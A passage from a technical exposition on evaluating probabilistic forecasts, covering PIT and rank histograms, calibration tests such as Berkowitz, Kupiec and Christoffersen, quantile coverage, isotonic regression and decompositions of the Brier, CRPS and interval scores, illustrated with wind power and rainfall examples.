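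where F(y−) is the CDF just below the outcome and V is uniform from 0 to 1. Calm days now receive values spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. A lump of 0.1 at full output would fill the range from 0.9 to 1 in the same way. If the farm actually produces nothing on 30% of such days, the lowest fifth of the histogram is half as high again as it should be.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) links the randomised PIT to the rank histogram. If several members equal the outcome, as when many predict zero output, the evaluator picks at random among the tied ranks. The rank is then M times the randomised PIT, rounded down, plus 1. In the five-member example, the PIT value is 0.6, so the rank is 5 × 0.6 + 1 = 4.

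Randomisation makes the histogram vary slightly each time the evaluator computes it. The evaluator can avoid this by spreading each calm day's count evenly over the range of the jump.

### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

Climatology gives a flat histogram, and it is the correct distribution for someone who knows nothing about the day's weather. But a forecaster whose distributions are wrong every day can also get a flat histogram if the errors cancel.

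Gneiting and colleagues simulate an outcome that is normal with mean μ and variance 1. Their "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted by 1, up or down according to a coin toss.

With all values measured from μ and Φ again the standard normal CDF, the forecast CDF is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] after an upward shift and ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)] after a downward one. If a is the upward forecast's quantile at level u, then ½[Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)] = u. The downward CDF also equals u at x = a − 1, so a − 1 is the downward forecast's quantile at that level. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probability Φ(a) on upward days and Φ(a − 1) on downward days. These probabilities average u, so the PIT values are exactly uniform. For example, 69% of outcomes fall below the forecast median on upward days and 31% on downward days.

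Hamill's example has three student forecasters who take turns at random. One is too high by 0.5, one is too low by 0.5, and the third has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The first two together produce a U-shaped histogram and the third a hump, and these shapes nearly cancel. The lowest tenth of the histogram contains 21.7%, 3.7% and 4.8% of the three students' PIT values, an average of 10.1%. The CDF of the pooled values never differs from the diagonal by more than 0.0032.

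| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the central 90% interval | Average width | Mean CRPS | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The ideal forecaster does clearly better on both scores, although all three forecasters have nearly the same coverage. The two wrong forecasters also fail a check that Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration, which requires the average of all a forecaster's distributions to match the distribution of all outcomes. The outcomes have a variance of 2, but the average distribution has a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's forecaster.

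Similar cancellation can happen over a year. Arnold and colleagues warn that a bias that reverses halfway through can leave the annual histogram close to flat, and they report such effects in real weather forecasts. Suppose forecasts are too high by half a standard deviation in winter and too low by the same amount in summer. A single standard deviation fitted to the whole year's errors will be about 12% too large. The lowest tenth of the histogram then contains 17.5% of the winter values and 2.7% of the summer ones, or 10.1% over the year. Separate histograms for each season would reveal the problem.

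### From probabilistic calibration to the ideal forecast

A forecaster whose PIT values are uniform over all cases is probabilistically calibrated. Auto-calibration is stricter and requires that whenever the forecaster issues a distribution F, the outcomes follow F. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, explain that a user should take an auto-calibrated forecast "as is", without shifting it or changing its spread.

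Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration. When forecasts are auto-calibrated, the outcomes in all cases with the same forecast F follow F, so their PIT values are uniform. The PIT values stay uniform when these cases are pooled across different forecasts.

PIT values can be uniform even when the forecast distribution is wrong every day, and *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) gives an example. Suppose output is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 every day. On odd days the forecaster puts half the probability evenly below 0.3 and half evenly above it. On even days the dividing point is 0.7. For u up to one half, the forecast quantile at level u is 0.6u on odd days and 1.4u on even days, which average u. The quantiles at higher levels also average u. Since output is uniform, the probability that it falls below a quantile equals the quantile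 itself, so the PIT values pooled over all days are exactly uniform. But a user should not trust a forecast median of 0.3, because output will be above 0.3 on 70% of the days with that forecast.

These forecasts are sharper than the true distribution as measured by entropy (−0.09 against 0), but their expected logarithmic score is worse (0.08 against 0). Knüppel and colleagues test for auto-calibration by comparing the mean score that the forecasts obtain with the mean score they would obtain if they were correct, which here are 0.08 and −0.09.

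An ideal forecast is the true distribution of the outcome given some body of information. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) gives an example of two different forecasts that are both ideal. One forecaster knows today's variance and issues a normal distribution. The other knows only the distribution that variance is drawn from, and issues a forecast with heavier tails.

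Every ideal forecast is auto-calibrated, because an outcome that follows F given all the forecaster's information also follows F given only the forecast. An auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information it contains, which may be very little. Climatology is auto-calibrated, so it would pass even a perfect test of auto-calibration.

Contrary to what Machete states, a forecaster can have both probabilistic and marginal calibration without being either ideal (meaning here that every forecast is the true distribution) or climatological. For example, suppose the true distribution is different on each of four days. A forecaster who issues the average of the first two distributions on both of the first two days, and the average of the last two on the other days, has both kinds of calibration exactly.

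### Tests for one-step-ahead forecasts

Consider hourly forecasts with a lead time of one hour, so that each forecaster knows the previous outcome before issuing the next forecast. Diebold and colleagues prove that if every forecast is the true distribution given all past outcomes, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. Whatever the past was, the next value is uniform, so earlier PIT values cannot help to predict it. (At longer lead times, neighbouring values can be dependent even for ideal forecasts.)

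Testing PIT values for independence can reveal errors that their histogram hides. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values of a series in which calm and volatile periods alternate, as they do in financial markets. They estimated the long-run distribution from the first half and used it unchanged as the forecast for the second half. The histogram was almost flat, but the squared deviations of the PIT values from their mean were correlated over time because extreme values clustered in the volatile periods. Diebold and colleagues recommend checking the first four powers of the deviations for such correlation, which can reveal neglected changes in the mean, variance, skewness and heaviness of the tails.

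The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test formally tests uniformity using the largest gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal. For n independent uniform values, the gap should exceed about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. The test can detect any departure from uniformity if the sample is large enough, but Diebold and colleagues object that a rejection doesn't indicate the cause.

Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, argues that tests based on such gaps need too much data, citing about 1,000 observations for a close relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. His alternative, published in *Testing Density Forecasts, with Applications to Risk Management* (2001), first converts each PIT value to z = Φ⁻¹(PIT). If the PIT values are independent and uniform, the z values are independent and standard normal. He then fits the model

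zₜ − μ = ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

and uses a likelihood-ratio test of whether μ = 0, ρ = 0 and the variance of ε is 1. The statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from estimating the three values freely. For correct forecasts, it exceeds 7.81 about 5% of the time in a large sample. A version for the tail uses only the size of outcomes beyond a chosen quantile.

The test gains power by checking only three numbers, so it can miss errors that leave all three unchanged. The normal forecast of the weather front has such an error. Its z values are (y − 0.5)/0.401, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 because the forecast has the correct mean and variance. None of them is near zero, where normal values are most common, but the test does not check this. If fronts arrive independently from day to day, the test rejects this forecast only about 2% of the time, less often than it rejects a correct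 one.

Ghalanos notes in *BerkowitzTest*, the documentation of a software function for this test, that the test does not explicitly check normality. The function therefore also returns the Jarque–Bera statistic, which checks whether the skewness and tail heaviness match those of a normal distribution. The table gives the approximate number of independent outcomes at which each statistic typically reaches its 5% critical value.

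| Error in the forecast | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Berkowitz | Jarque–Bera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 50 | 30 | never |
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 640 | 70 | never |
| Normal forecast of the weather front | 20 | never | 40 |
| Unfocused forecaster | never | never | never |

No single test is best for every error. For skewed or two-peaked variables, Berkowitz's test needs a normality check or a histogram alongside it. It also largely misses the volatile periods in the simulation by Diebold and colleagues, because ρ measures the correlation between successive z values but not between their squares. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) proposes a test that does not require the evaluator to specify the form of the dependence.

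The unfocused forecaster passes all three tests because its PIT values are independent as well as uniform. Arnold and colleagues give a version in which each outcome is normally distributed around the previous one, so the series is strongly dependent, yet the PIT values are still independent and uniform. Machete is therefore wrong to treat independent, uniform PIT values as proof of a correct model.

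A missed second peak can be just as invisible. Suppose that on one day in five, at random, a weather front has an even chance of arriving, and that output on the other days is spread evenly over the values that cannot occur on these front days. Over all days, output is uniform from 0 to 1. A forecaster who issues that uniform distribution every day gets independent, uniform PIT values and passes every test above, but misses both peaks on every front day. An evaluator could find the error by using weather forecasts to identify the front days in advance and plotting a ten-bin PIT histogram for those days alone. The six middle bins would be empty.

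## Quantile and interval coverage

A PIT histogram checks the whole forecast distribution at once, but many users rely on a single quantile or interval, which they can check by counting hits. For a quantile forecast q at level τ, the hit indicator is 1 if the outcome is at or below q and 0 otherwise. Its average over many forecasts is the quantile's coverage, which should be close to τ. For an interval, the indicator is 1 if the outcome falls inside, so a correct 80% interval covers about 80% of outcomes.

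### Right coverage with both ends wrong

A central 80% interval should leave 10% of outcomes below it and 10% above. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, point out that the usual check counts only the total outside the interval.

The difference matters for skewed variables. Suppose that in light winds a farm's output follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. The correct central 80% interval runs from 0.011 to 0.230. A forecaster who centres the interval on the mean can also reach 80% coverage, with one from 0.006 to 0.194, but only 5.7% of outcomes fall below that interval and 14.3% fall above it. A grid operator who expects output above the upper end one time in ten will see this about one time in seven. The evaluator should therefore report the coverage of each end separately.

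### Coverage at many levels

A reliability diagram plots the observed coverage of each quantile against its nominal level, and correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. For continuous forecasts, the curve is the empirical CDF of the PIT values. The average calibration error is the mean absolute gap between the curve and the diagonal over a chosen set of levels. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) uses 100 levels. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which compares 14 general forecasting models on 55 datasets, uses nine levels, from 10% to 90%.

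The table shows both measures for normal forecasts of a normal outcome.

| Forecast | Coverage of 10% quantile | Of 50% quantile | Of 90% quantile | Of central 80% interval | Average calibration error, nine levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 0 |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 69% | 96% | 75% | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation half the true value | 26% | 50% | 74% | 48% | 0.10 |

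The narrow forecast has the smaller average error, although its 80% interval contains less than half of the outcomes. Its quantiles near the median are almost right, and they pull the average down. The same happens with real models. Sundial, one of the 14, had an average calibration error of 0.147, but its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

### How many forecasts a coverage check needs

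If n forecasts are correct and their hits are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(τ(1 − τ)/n). For a 90% quantile and 200 forecasts, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. An observed coverage of 87% or 93% is therefore no evidence of an error. (Forecasts with overlapping lead times contain less information than their number suggests, so the true error is larger.)

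The standard error shrinks towards the tails, but the probability being checked shrinks faster.

| Quantile | Outcomes expected above it | Standard error with 200 forecasts | Forecasts needed for a standard error one tenth of the expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.5 points | 100 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.1 points | 900 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.5 points | 1,900 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.7 points | 9,900 |

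With one forecast a day, 9,900 forecasts take 27 years.

Sampling error also inflates the average calibration error, because the average uses absolute gaps, so positive and negative gaps cannot cancel. With 200 independent cases and nine levels, even a perfect forecaster has an expected average error of about 0.024.

### Testing the hit rate

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test of whether a hit rate is compatible with its nominal level. Suppose x of n outcomes fall above a quantile, where the expected share is p and the observed share is p̂ = x/n. The test statistic is

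2[x ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))].

The likelihood-ratio statistic for coverage is zero if the observed share of outcomes above the quantile equals the nominal share. For correct forecasts, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in a large sample. With 200 forecasts of a 90% quantile, the forecasts pass the test at the 5% level if 13 to 28 outcomes fall above the quantile.

Banks use this test to check their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. The test often misses serious errors. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) considers a bank whose losses exceed its reported figure on 3% of days. Kupiec calculated that the test would detect this error only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two years.

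The 3.84 threshold is also unreliable this far into the tail. Over 250 days, there is an 8% chance that no loss exceeds a correct 1% forecast. The test statistic is then 5.03, so the test rejects the forecast. The test also rejects correct forecasts when too many large losses happen by chance, which brings the false rejection rate to almost 10% instead of 5%. The evaluator can avoid these excess rejections by calculating the threshold from the binomial distribution.

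### Testing whether misses cluster

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the outcomes. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only average coverage, even when the size of forecast errors clearly changed over time. A forecaster who uses the same spread in calm and stormy weather can have the right number of misses overall, but most of them will come during storms.

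Christoffersen's test compares the chance of a miss just after another miss with the chance at other times. For example, an evaluator could use it to check a 90% quantile, issued one hour ahead, over 200 pairs of consecutive hours.

| Previous hour | Pairs | Misses in the next hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| No miss | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
| All | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Kupiec's statistic is zero because the overall share is exactly right. The independence statistic is 14.9, far above the threshold of 3.84. It is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using two separate shares instead of one. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the hit rate and clustering, with a threshold of 5.99.

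The joint test is only slightly more powerful than Kupiec's test in small samples. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250 days of returns with changing volatility and tested a 1% quantile forecast from a normal distribution with the correct long-run variance. Kupiec's test rejected this forecast in 21% of simulations and the joint test in 25%.

The independence test also compares only neighbouring periods. If an hourly electricity price forecast is too narrow every evening at 18:00, the misses are 24 hours apart, so the test doesn't compare them with each other. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that the test is unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, and study a modified version and a regression-based alternative. The test is also unsuitable for forecasts issued more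 than one step ahead, because a single weather front that arrives late can cause several misses in a row even if the forecasts are correct.

### Coverage among similar forecasts

Errors can also cancel between different kinds of weather. Suppose a forecaster issues a 10% quantile of 0.02 in calm cases and 0.50 in windy ones.

| Cases | Forecasts | Outcomes at or below the quantile | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
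| Calm | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Windy | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The overall coverage is correct, but a producer who promises to deliver the 10% quantile will fall short three times as often in windy cases as in calm ones. If calm and windy cases occur in random order, the hits are independent with a probability of 10%, so neither Kupiec's test nor Christoffersen's can detect the error.

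Quantile-conditioned calibration rules this out. It requires that

P(Y ≤ q | q) = τ,

so among all cases with the same forecast quantile q, a share τ of outcomes should be at or below it. This is weaker than auto-calibration, which groups cases by the whole forecast distribution. It is still strong enough to catch Machete's alternating forecaster, whose PIT values were exactly uniform although every median was wrong.

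The general forecasting models have the same kind of error. Moirai-Small's average calibration error on hourly air pollution, pooled over lead times, was only 0.015. But 2% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile forecast when that forecast was in its lowest fifth, and 26% did when it was in its highest fifth. The patterns were similar for traffic speeds and electricity use. These models' forecasts were too extreme, so outcomes tended to be lower than the high forecasts implied and higher than the low ones.

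The size of such errors is easier to judge in units of output. For weather forecasts 60 hours ahead, *Interpretable random forest models through forward variable selection* (2020) groups cases by the forecast quantile and plots the same quantile of the outcomes in each group against the average forecast. This plot is usually called a quantile reliability diagram, though some papers use that name for the plot of coverage against level. If output in the windy cases is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a forecast 10% quantile of 0.50 with 15% coverage should have been about 0.475.

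Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, base formal tests on a similar comparison. They fit a straight line that predicts the outcome's quantile from the forecast quantile. For correct forecasts, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

### Isotonic regression

Forecast quantiles rarely repeat exactly, so the evaluator has to group similar values, and the result can depend on where the groups begin and end. Isotonic regression chooses the groups automatically by finding the non-decreasing curve closest to the hit indicators in squared error. The evaluator sorts the cases by forecast value and, wherever a fitted value is higher than the next, replaces both with their average, repeating this until no value is higher than the next.

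Here is the result for eight forecasts of the median.

| Forecast median | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit indicator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional calibration error is the mean distance between the fit and the nominal level, and it equals 0.25 here. The ordinary coverage error is zero because four of the eight outcomes are hits, which matches the nominal level of 0.5.

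Eight cases are too few to show a real problem, since an isotonic fit turns almost any random sequence into a rising curve. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* estimates this effect by shuffling the hit records among the series in a dataset 999 times, which removes any real link between forecast values and hits. In datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, the conditional error exceeded the ordinary error by 0.063 on average, of which 0.043 was noise. With at least 1,000 windows, the excess was 0.035, of which 0.011 was noise. The excess was statistically significant for 65% of the 686 combinations of model and dataset that the study could test.

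Because the fitted curve cannot fall, isotonic regression can miss errors in the opposite direction. If coverage were 15% in the calm cases and 5% in the windy ones, the method would average both to 10% and show no error. This happens when forecasts vary too little with the weather, so they are too high in calm cases and too low in windy ones. An evaluator can check for this pattern by also fitting a non-increasing curve.

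### Lumps of probability and ties

Counting hits can make a perfect forecast look wrong if the outcome often takes exactly the same value. Suppose a wind farm produces nothing 20% of the time. Its true 10% quantile is then zero, and 20% of outcomes are at or below it. Solar power is an extreme case because every quantile is zero at night, so every outcome is a hit. If half of all hours are dark, a perfect solar forecast has an average calibration error of 0.25 over nine levels, much worse than Sundial's 0.147.

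The remedy is to calculate two hit rates. The lower hit rate is the share of outcomes strictly below the quantile, and the upper hit rate is the share at or below it. A correct quantile has a lower hit rate of at most τ and an upper hit rate of at least τ, apart from sampling error. For the wind farm's 10% quantile, the two rates are 0% and 20%, so the forecast meets both conditions.

The check can still detect a wrong probability of zero output. If the forecaster gives zero output a probability of 20% but the farm is idle 30% of the time, her 25% quantile is above zero. At least 30% of outcomes are strictly below that quantile, so the forecast fails.

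Allen and colleagues apply the same rule to each end of an interval. A common alternative requires only that an interval contain at least 80% of outcomes, so intervals that are far too wide also pass.

Tiny forecast errors near a lump can change the hit rates a lot. If a model puts the 10% quantile at −0.001 instead of zero, both hit rates drop to 0%. Moirai-Large made this kind of error on a dataset of car part sales in which 79% of outcomes were zero. Moving impossible forecasts to the nearest physical limit before counting fixes this.

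### Why coverage must not rank forecasts

A forecaster can get perfect coverage without knowing anything about the weather. Suppose output is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and each day a forecaster issues a 90% quantile of 1 with probability 0.9 and of 0 otherwise. In the long run, 90% of outcomes fall at or below the forecast, and the misses are independent, so the forecasts satisfy the null hypotheses of both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests. Their expected pinball loss is 0.09, twice the 0.045 from always issuing the true quantile of 0.9.

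A check of quantile-conditioned calibration would expose this forecaster, but it can't show which of two calibrated forecasts is more useful. Climatology, for example, would pass. Coverage also doesn't measure the size of a miss, as *Nearest-Neighbor Based Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasting with Applications in Photovoltaic Systems* (2017) notes for solar power.

Even when two forecasters differ only in calibration, the one with coverage closer to 90% may just be lucky. Suppose one forecaster issues the true 90% quantile and another always issues the 88% quantile instead. Over the same 200 independent outcomes, the second forecaster's coverage will be closer to 90% about 30% of the time. The evaluator should rank quantile forecasts by pinball loss and intervals by the interval score, and use coverage to find out what needs correcting.

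## Splitting a mean score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Coverage can reveal that forecasts need correcting, but it doesn't show how much their errors add to the score. To measure that, an evaluator can correct the forecasts after the event and score them again. This takes three mean scores over the same outcomes: S for the forecasts as issued, S_cal for a recalibrated version, and S_ref for a reference that always issues the unconditional distribution of the outcomes. Then

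S = (S − S_cal) − (S_ref − S_cal) + S_ref,

or miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Miscalibration is the improvement that recalibration would bring. Discrimination is the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the reference, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. Many papers call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

Siegert points out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the equation holds for any score because it only adds and subtracts the same numbers. Whether the terms are meaningful depends on how the evaluator recalibrates the forecasts.

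In theory, the right recalibration replaces each forecast F with G_F, the true distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issues F. Her expected score on those occasions is H(G_F) + d(F, G_F), the entropy plus the divergence. If Ḡ is the unconditional distribution, the reference's expected score on the same occasions is H(G_F) + d(Ḡ, G_F), which averages H(Ḡ) over all occasions. Subtracting one average from the other gives

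mean score = E d(F, G_F) − E d(Ḡ, G_F) + H(Ḡ).

Divergences are never negative under a proper score, so miscalibration and discrimination are never negative either. Bröcker (2008) derived this for outcomes with finitely many categories in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, and Waghmare and Ziegel give the general form.

### A worked example with the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a wind farm's output will exceed half its capacity, on 20 days.

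| Forecast probability | Days | Days with high output | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

The squared errors add up to 1.70, 1.25 and 0.85 in the three groups, so the mean Brier score is 3.80/20 = 0.19. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its group lowers the score to 0.18. Output was high on 8 of the 20 days, so the reference forecast is always 0.4 and its score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Miscalibration is therefore 0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01, discrimination is 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06 and uncertainty is 0.24. Together they give the mean score, 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.19.

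Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the terms are also mean squared distances. Every forecast is 0.1 away from its observed frequency, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Discrimination is the mean squared distance of the observed frequencies from the overall frequency, 0.4. The middle group adds nothing to it because high output was as common on those days as overall.

This recalibration fails if the forecaster never repeats a probability. Each group then contains one day, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the recalibrated forecasts are perfect. Miscalibration equals the whole score and discrimination equals uncertainty, however good or bad the original forecasts were.

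Grouping similar probabilities into bins avoids this, but the result depends on the recalibration method. Siegert forecast whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the one before. Recalibrating with five bins gave a miscalibration of 0.022 and a discrimination of 0.125, while logistic regression gave 0.010 and 0.113. Changing the method always shifts both terms by the same amount, because their difference is S − S_ref, which doesn't depend on the recalibration.

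Isotonic regression needs no bins, and for yes-or-no events it also works with other proper scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses it to split both the Brier score and the logarithmic score of solar flare forecasts. The uncertainty term is 0.211 for the Brier score and 0.614 for the logarithmic score, so the sizes of terms from different scores aren't comparable.

### Five ways to split the CRPS

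Guillem Candille and Olivier Talagrand extended Murphy's method to the CRPS in 2005. They group cases with the same forecast distribution and replace that forecast with the distribution of the group's outcomes. The resulting miscalibration term measures departures from auto-calibration, the strictest kind of calibration. But two forecast distributions are even less likely to be identical than two forecast probabilities. When every forecast is different, each recalibrated distribution puts all its probability on the outcome that occurred and has a CRPS of zero. Grouping similar distributions brings back the problem of choosing bins.

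An evaluator can also use isotonic regression to split the Brier score at each threshold x, then add up the terms over all thresholds. This measures threshold calibration, which requires that among cases where the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x is p, a share p of outcomes is at or below x. Another option is to split the pinball loss at each quantile level, average over levels and double the result, which measures quantile-conditioned calibration at every level. Neither approach can produce negative terms, but both treat each threshold or level separately, so if two forecast CDFs cross, the recalibrated probabilities can fall as the threshold rises, and the recalibrated quantiles can cross.

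Hans Hersbach's method, from 2000, is for ensembles. Between its ℓth and (ℓ+1)th members in order of size, an ensemble of M members has a CDF of ℓ/M. Hersbach compares this with o_ℓ, roughly the frequency of outcomes below the middle of that gap, and weights the squared difference by the gap's average width g_ℓ:

miscalibration = Σ g_ℓ (ℓ/M − o_ℓ)².

Outcomes beyond the outermost ensemble members get separate terms. The miscalibration term is closely related to the flatness of the rank histogram, though a flat histogram is neither sufficient nor necessary for the term to be zero. Discrimination is the remainder that balances the equation, so it can be negative.

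A forecaster with a sign error shows how that happens. In the simulation with a normal outcome of mean μ and variance 1, she centres her forecasts on −μ and gives them a variance of 5. Her errors also have a variance of 5, so her PIT histogram is flat. Her expected CRPS is 1.26, much worse than the 0.80 of climatology. The version of Hersbach's method for continuous distributions gives a miscalibration of zero and a discrimination of −0.46. Measured against auto-calibration, her miscalibration is 0.70 and her discrimination 0.23, because a user who knew about the error could reverse the sign and obtain the ideal forecast.

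Arnold and colleagues recalibrate whole distributions with isotonic distributional regression. One forecast counts as higher than another if its CDF is nowhere above the other's. The method finds the set of distributions with the lowest mean CRPS on the evaluated cases, under the condition that a higher forecast never gets a lower recalibrated distribution. The original forecasts and the reference both meet this condition, so the recalibrated forecasts score at least as well as either, and no term can be negative. The sign error now gives a miscalibration of 0.46 and a discrimination of zero, because a correction that preserves the forecasts' order cannot use her information.

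This measures isotonic calibration, which is weaker than auto-calibration but implies both threshold and quantile calibration. Arnold and colleagues prove that its miscalibration term is at least as large as the terms from decomposing the score by threshold or by quantile level, and at most as large as Candille and Talagrand's.

The table shows how much the choice matters for ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport one day ahead. The mean CRPS is 0.75 mm and the uncertainty 1.21 mm. The Hersbach row uses a slightly modified version from the same paper.

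| Method | Calibration it measures | Terms that can be negative | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candille–Talagrand | Auto-calibration | None | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic | Isotonic calibration | None | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Quantile levels | Quantile-conditioned calibration | None | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Thresholds | Threshold calibration | None | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach | Roughly, a flat rank histogram | Discrimination | 0.08 | 0.54 |

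The isotonic method's estimate of miscalibration is about four times that of Hersbach's method, so values from papers that use different methods aren't comparable. Some of the isotonic estimate of 0.34 mm may also be overfitting, because the method is fitted and scored on the same outcomes.

Overfitting is worse when few forecasts are comparable. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither counts as higher. Arnold and colleagues cut off the distributions outside a range that contains all the outcomes, which removes crossings in the tails. Wind power has a natural range from 0 to full capacity, but a narrow forecast and a wide one with the same centre still cross inside it. If most pairs of forecasts cross like this, the isotonic method has the same defect as Candille and Talagrand's.

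The isotonic method's computing time grows with the square of the number of forecasts, and Arnold and colleagues suggest the modified Hersbach method for very large datasets. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, notes that the CRPS of two pooled samples is the weighted average of their separate scores. He adds that Hersbach's terms don't combine this way, so averaging the miscalibration of twelve months doesn't give the miscalibration of the year.

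The isotonic method can't split the logarithmic score of a density forecast, because its recalibrated distributions are step functions and have no density.

### Rainfall forecasts for four cities

Arnold and colleagues applied the isotonic method to forecasts of 24-hour rainfall at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. The raw forecasts came from the 52-member ECMWF ensemble. Five statistical methods, trained on data from 2007 to 2014, corrected these forecasts, and the evaluation covered 2015 and 2016.

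The mean CRPS rose with lead time because discrimination fell. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. At Frankfurt one day ahead, isotonic recalibration would have lowered its mean CRPS from 0.75 mm to 0.41 mm. That target is optimistic because the recalibration used the outcomes of the same days.

All five corrections improved the CRPS considerably. The two that use the same fixed family of distributions for every forecast discriminated better, and the three more flexible ones were better calibrated. Two of the flexible methods are versions of isotonic distributional regression, which may help them on a measure of isotonic calibration. But the training and evaluation years were separate, so low miscalibration was not guaranteed.

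### Splitting the interval score

Allen and colleagues extended the isotonic method to prediction intervals. The reference forecast is a constant interval between the unconditional quantiles of the outcomes. One interval counts as higher than another if both its ends are at least as high, so nested intervals aren't comparable. Isotonic calibration of intervals is stricter than correct coverage at each end. As before, the miscalibration and discrimination terms can't be negative.

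They tested the method on 1,000 cases from the simulation described earlier, with 90% intervals. The unfocused forecaster's intervals covered 89% of outcomes and would have passed a coverage check, but the split still detected miscalibration. A forecaster who centred her intervals on −μ without widening them had an interval score of 14.55, against 5.92 for climatology. Her discrimination was zero, so miscalibration accounted for the whole difference of about 8.6.

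Allen and colleagues compared eight methods of making 90% intervals on three real datasets, and all eight had roughly the right coverage. On the smallest dataset, school test results with 433 test cases, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most methods, so they scored worse than a constant interval. The individual terms are unreliable here because Allen and colleagues recommend having about 500 cases or more. The comparison with a constant interval is more reliable because it depends only on S − S_ref. One method had unusually high miscalibration and discrimination, probably because it often produced nested intervals, which left the recalibration with few comparable pairs.

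### What the split shows across lead times

If an evaluator scores every lead time on the same target times, the outcomes and therefore the uncertainty term are the same for each. Any rise in the mean score with lead time must then come from more miscalibration or less discrimination. A statistical correction can reduce miscalibration, but improving discrimination requires new information or better use of existing information.

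Suppose, for example, that the simulated forecaster whose signal has correlation ρ with μ ignores the error in her signal and always issues a normal distribution centred on it, with variance 1. As the lead time grows, ρ falls and her forecasts become both too extreme and too narrow.

| Correlation ρ | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
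| 0.8 | 0.672 | 0.014 | 0.140 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.798 |

Her score worsens by 0.254 between the top and bottom rows. Lost discrimination accounts for 0.182 of this and miscalibration for 0.071. At ρ = 0.5 she does worse than climatology, although her signal is still informative. Recalibration would bring her score down only to 0.746, slightly better than climatology.

Since extra information can't worsen the expected score of a forecaster who uses it correctly, discrimination should not increase with lead time. If it is higher six hours ahead than two hours ahead, the two-hour forecast is probably leaving out useful information. For example, it may come from a purely statistical model that ignores the weather forecast.

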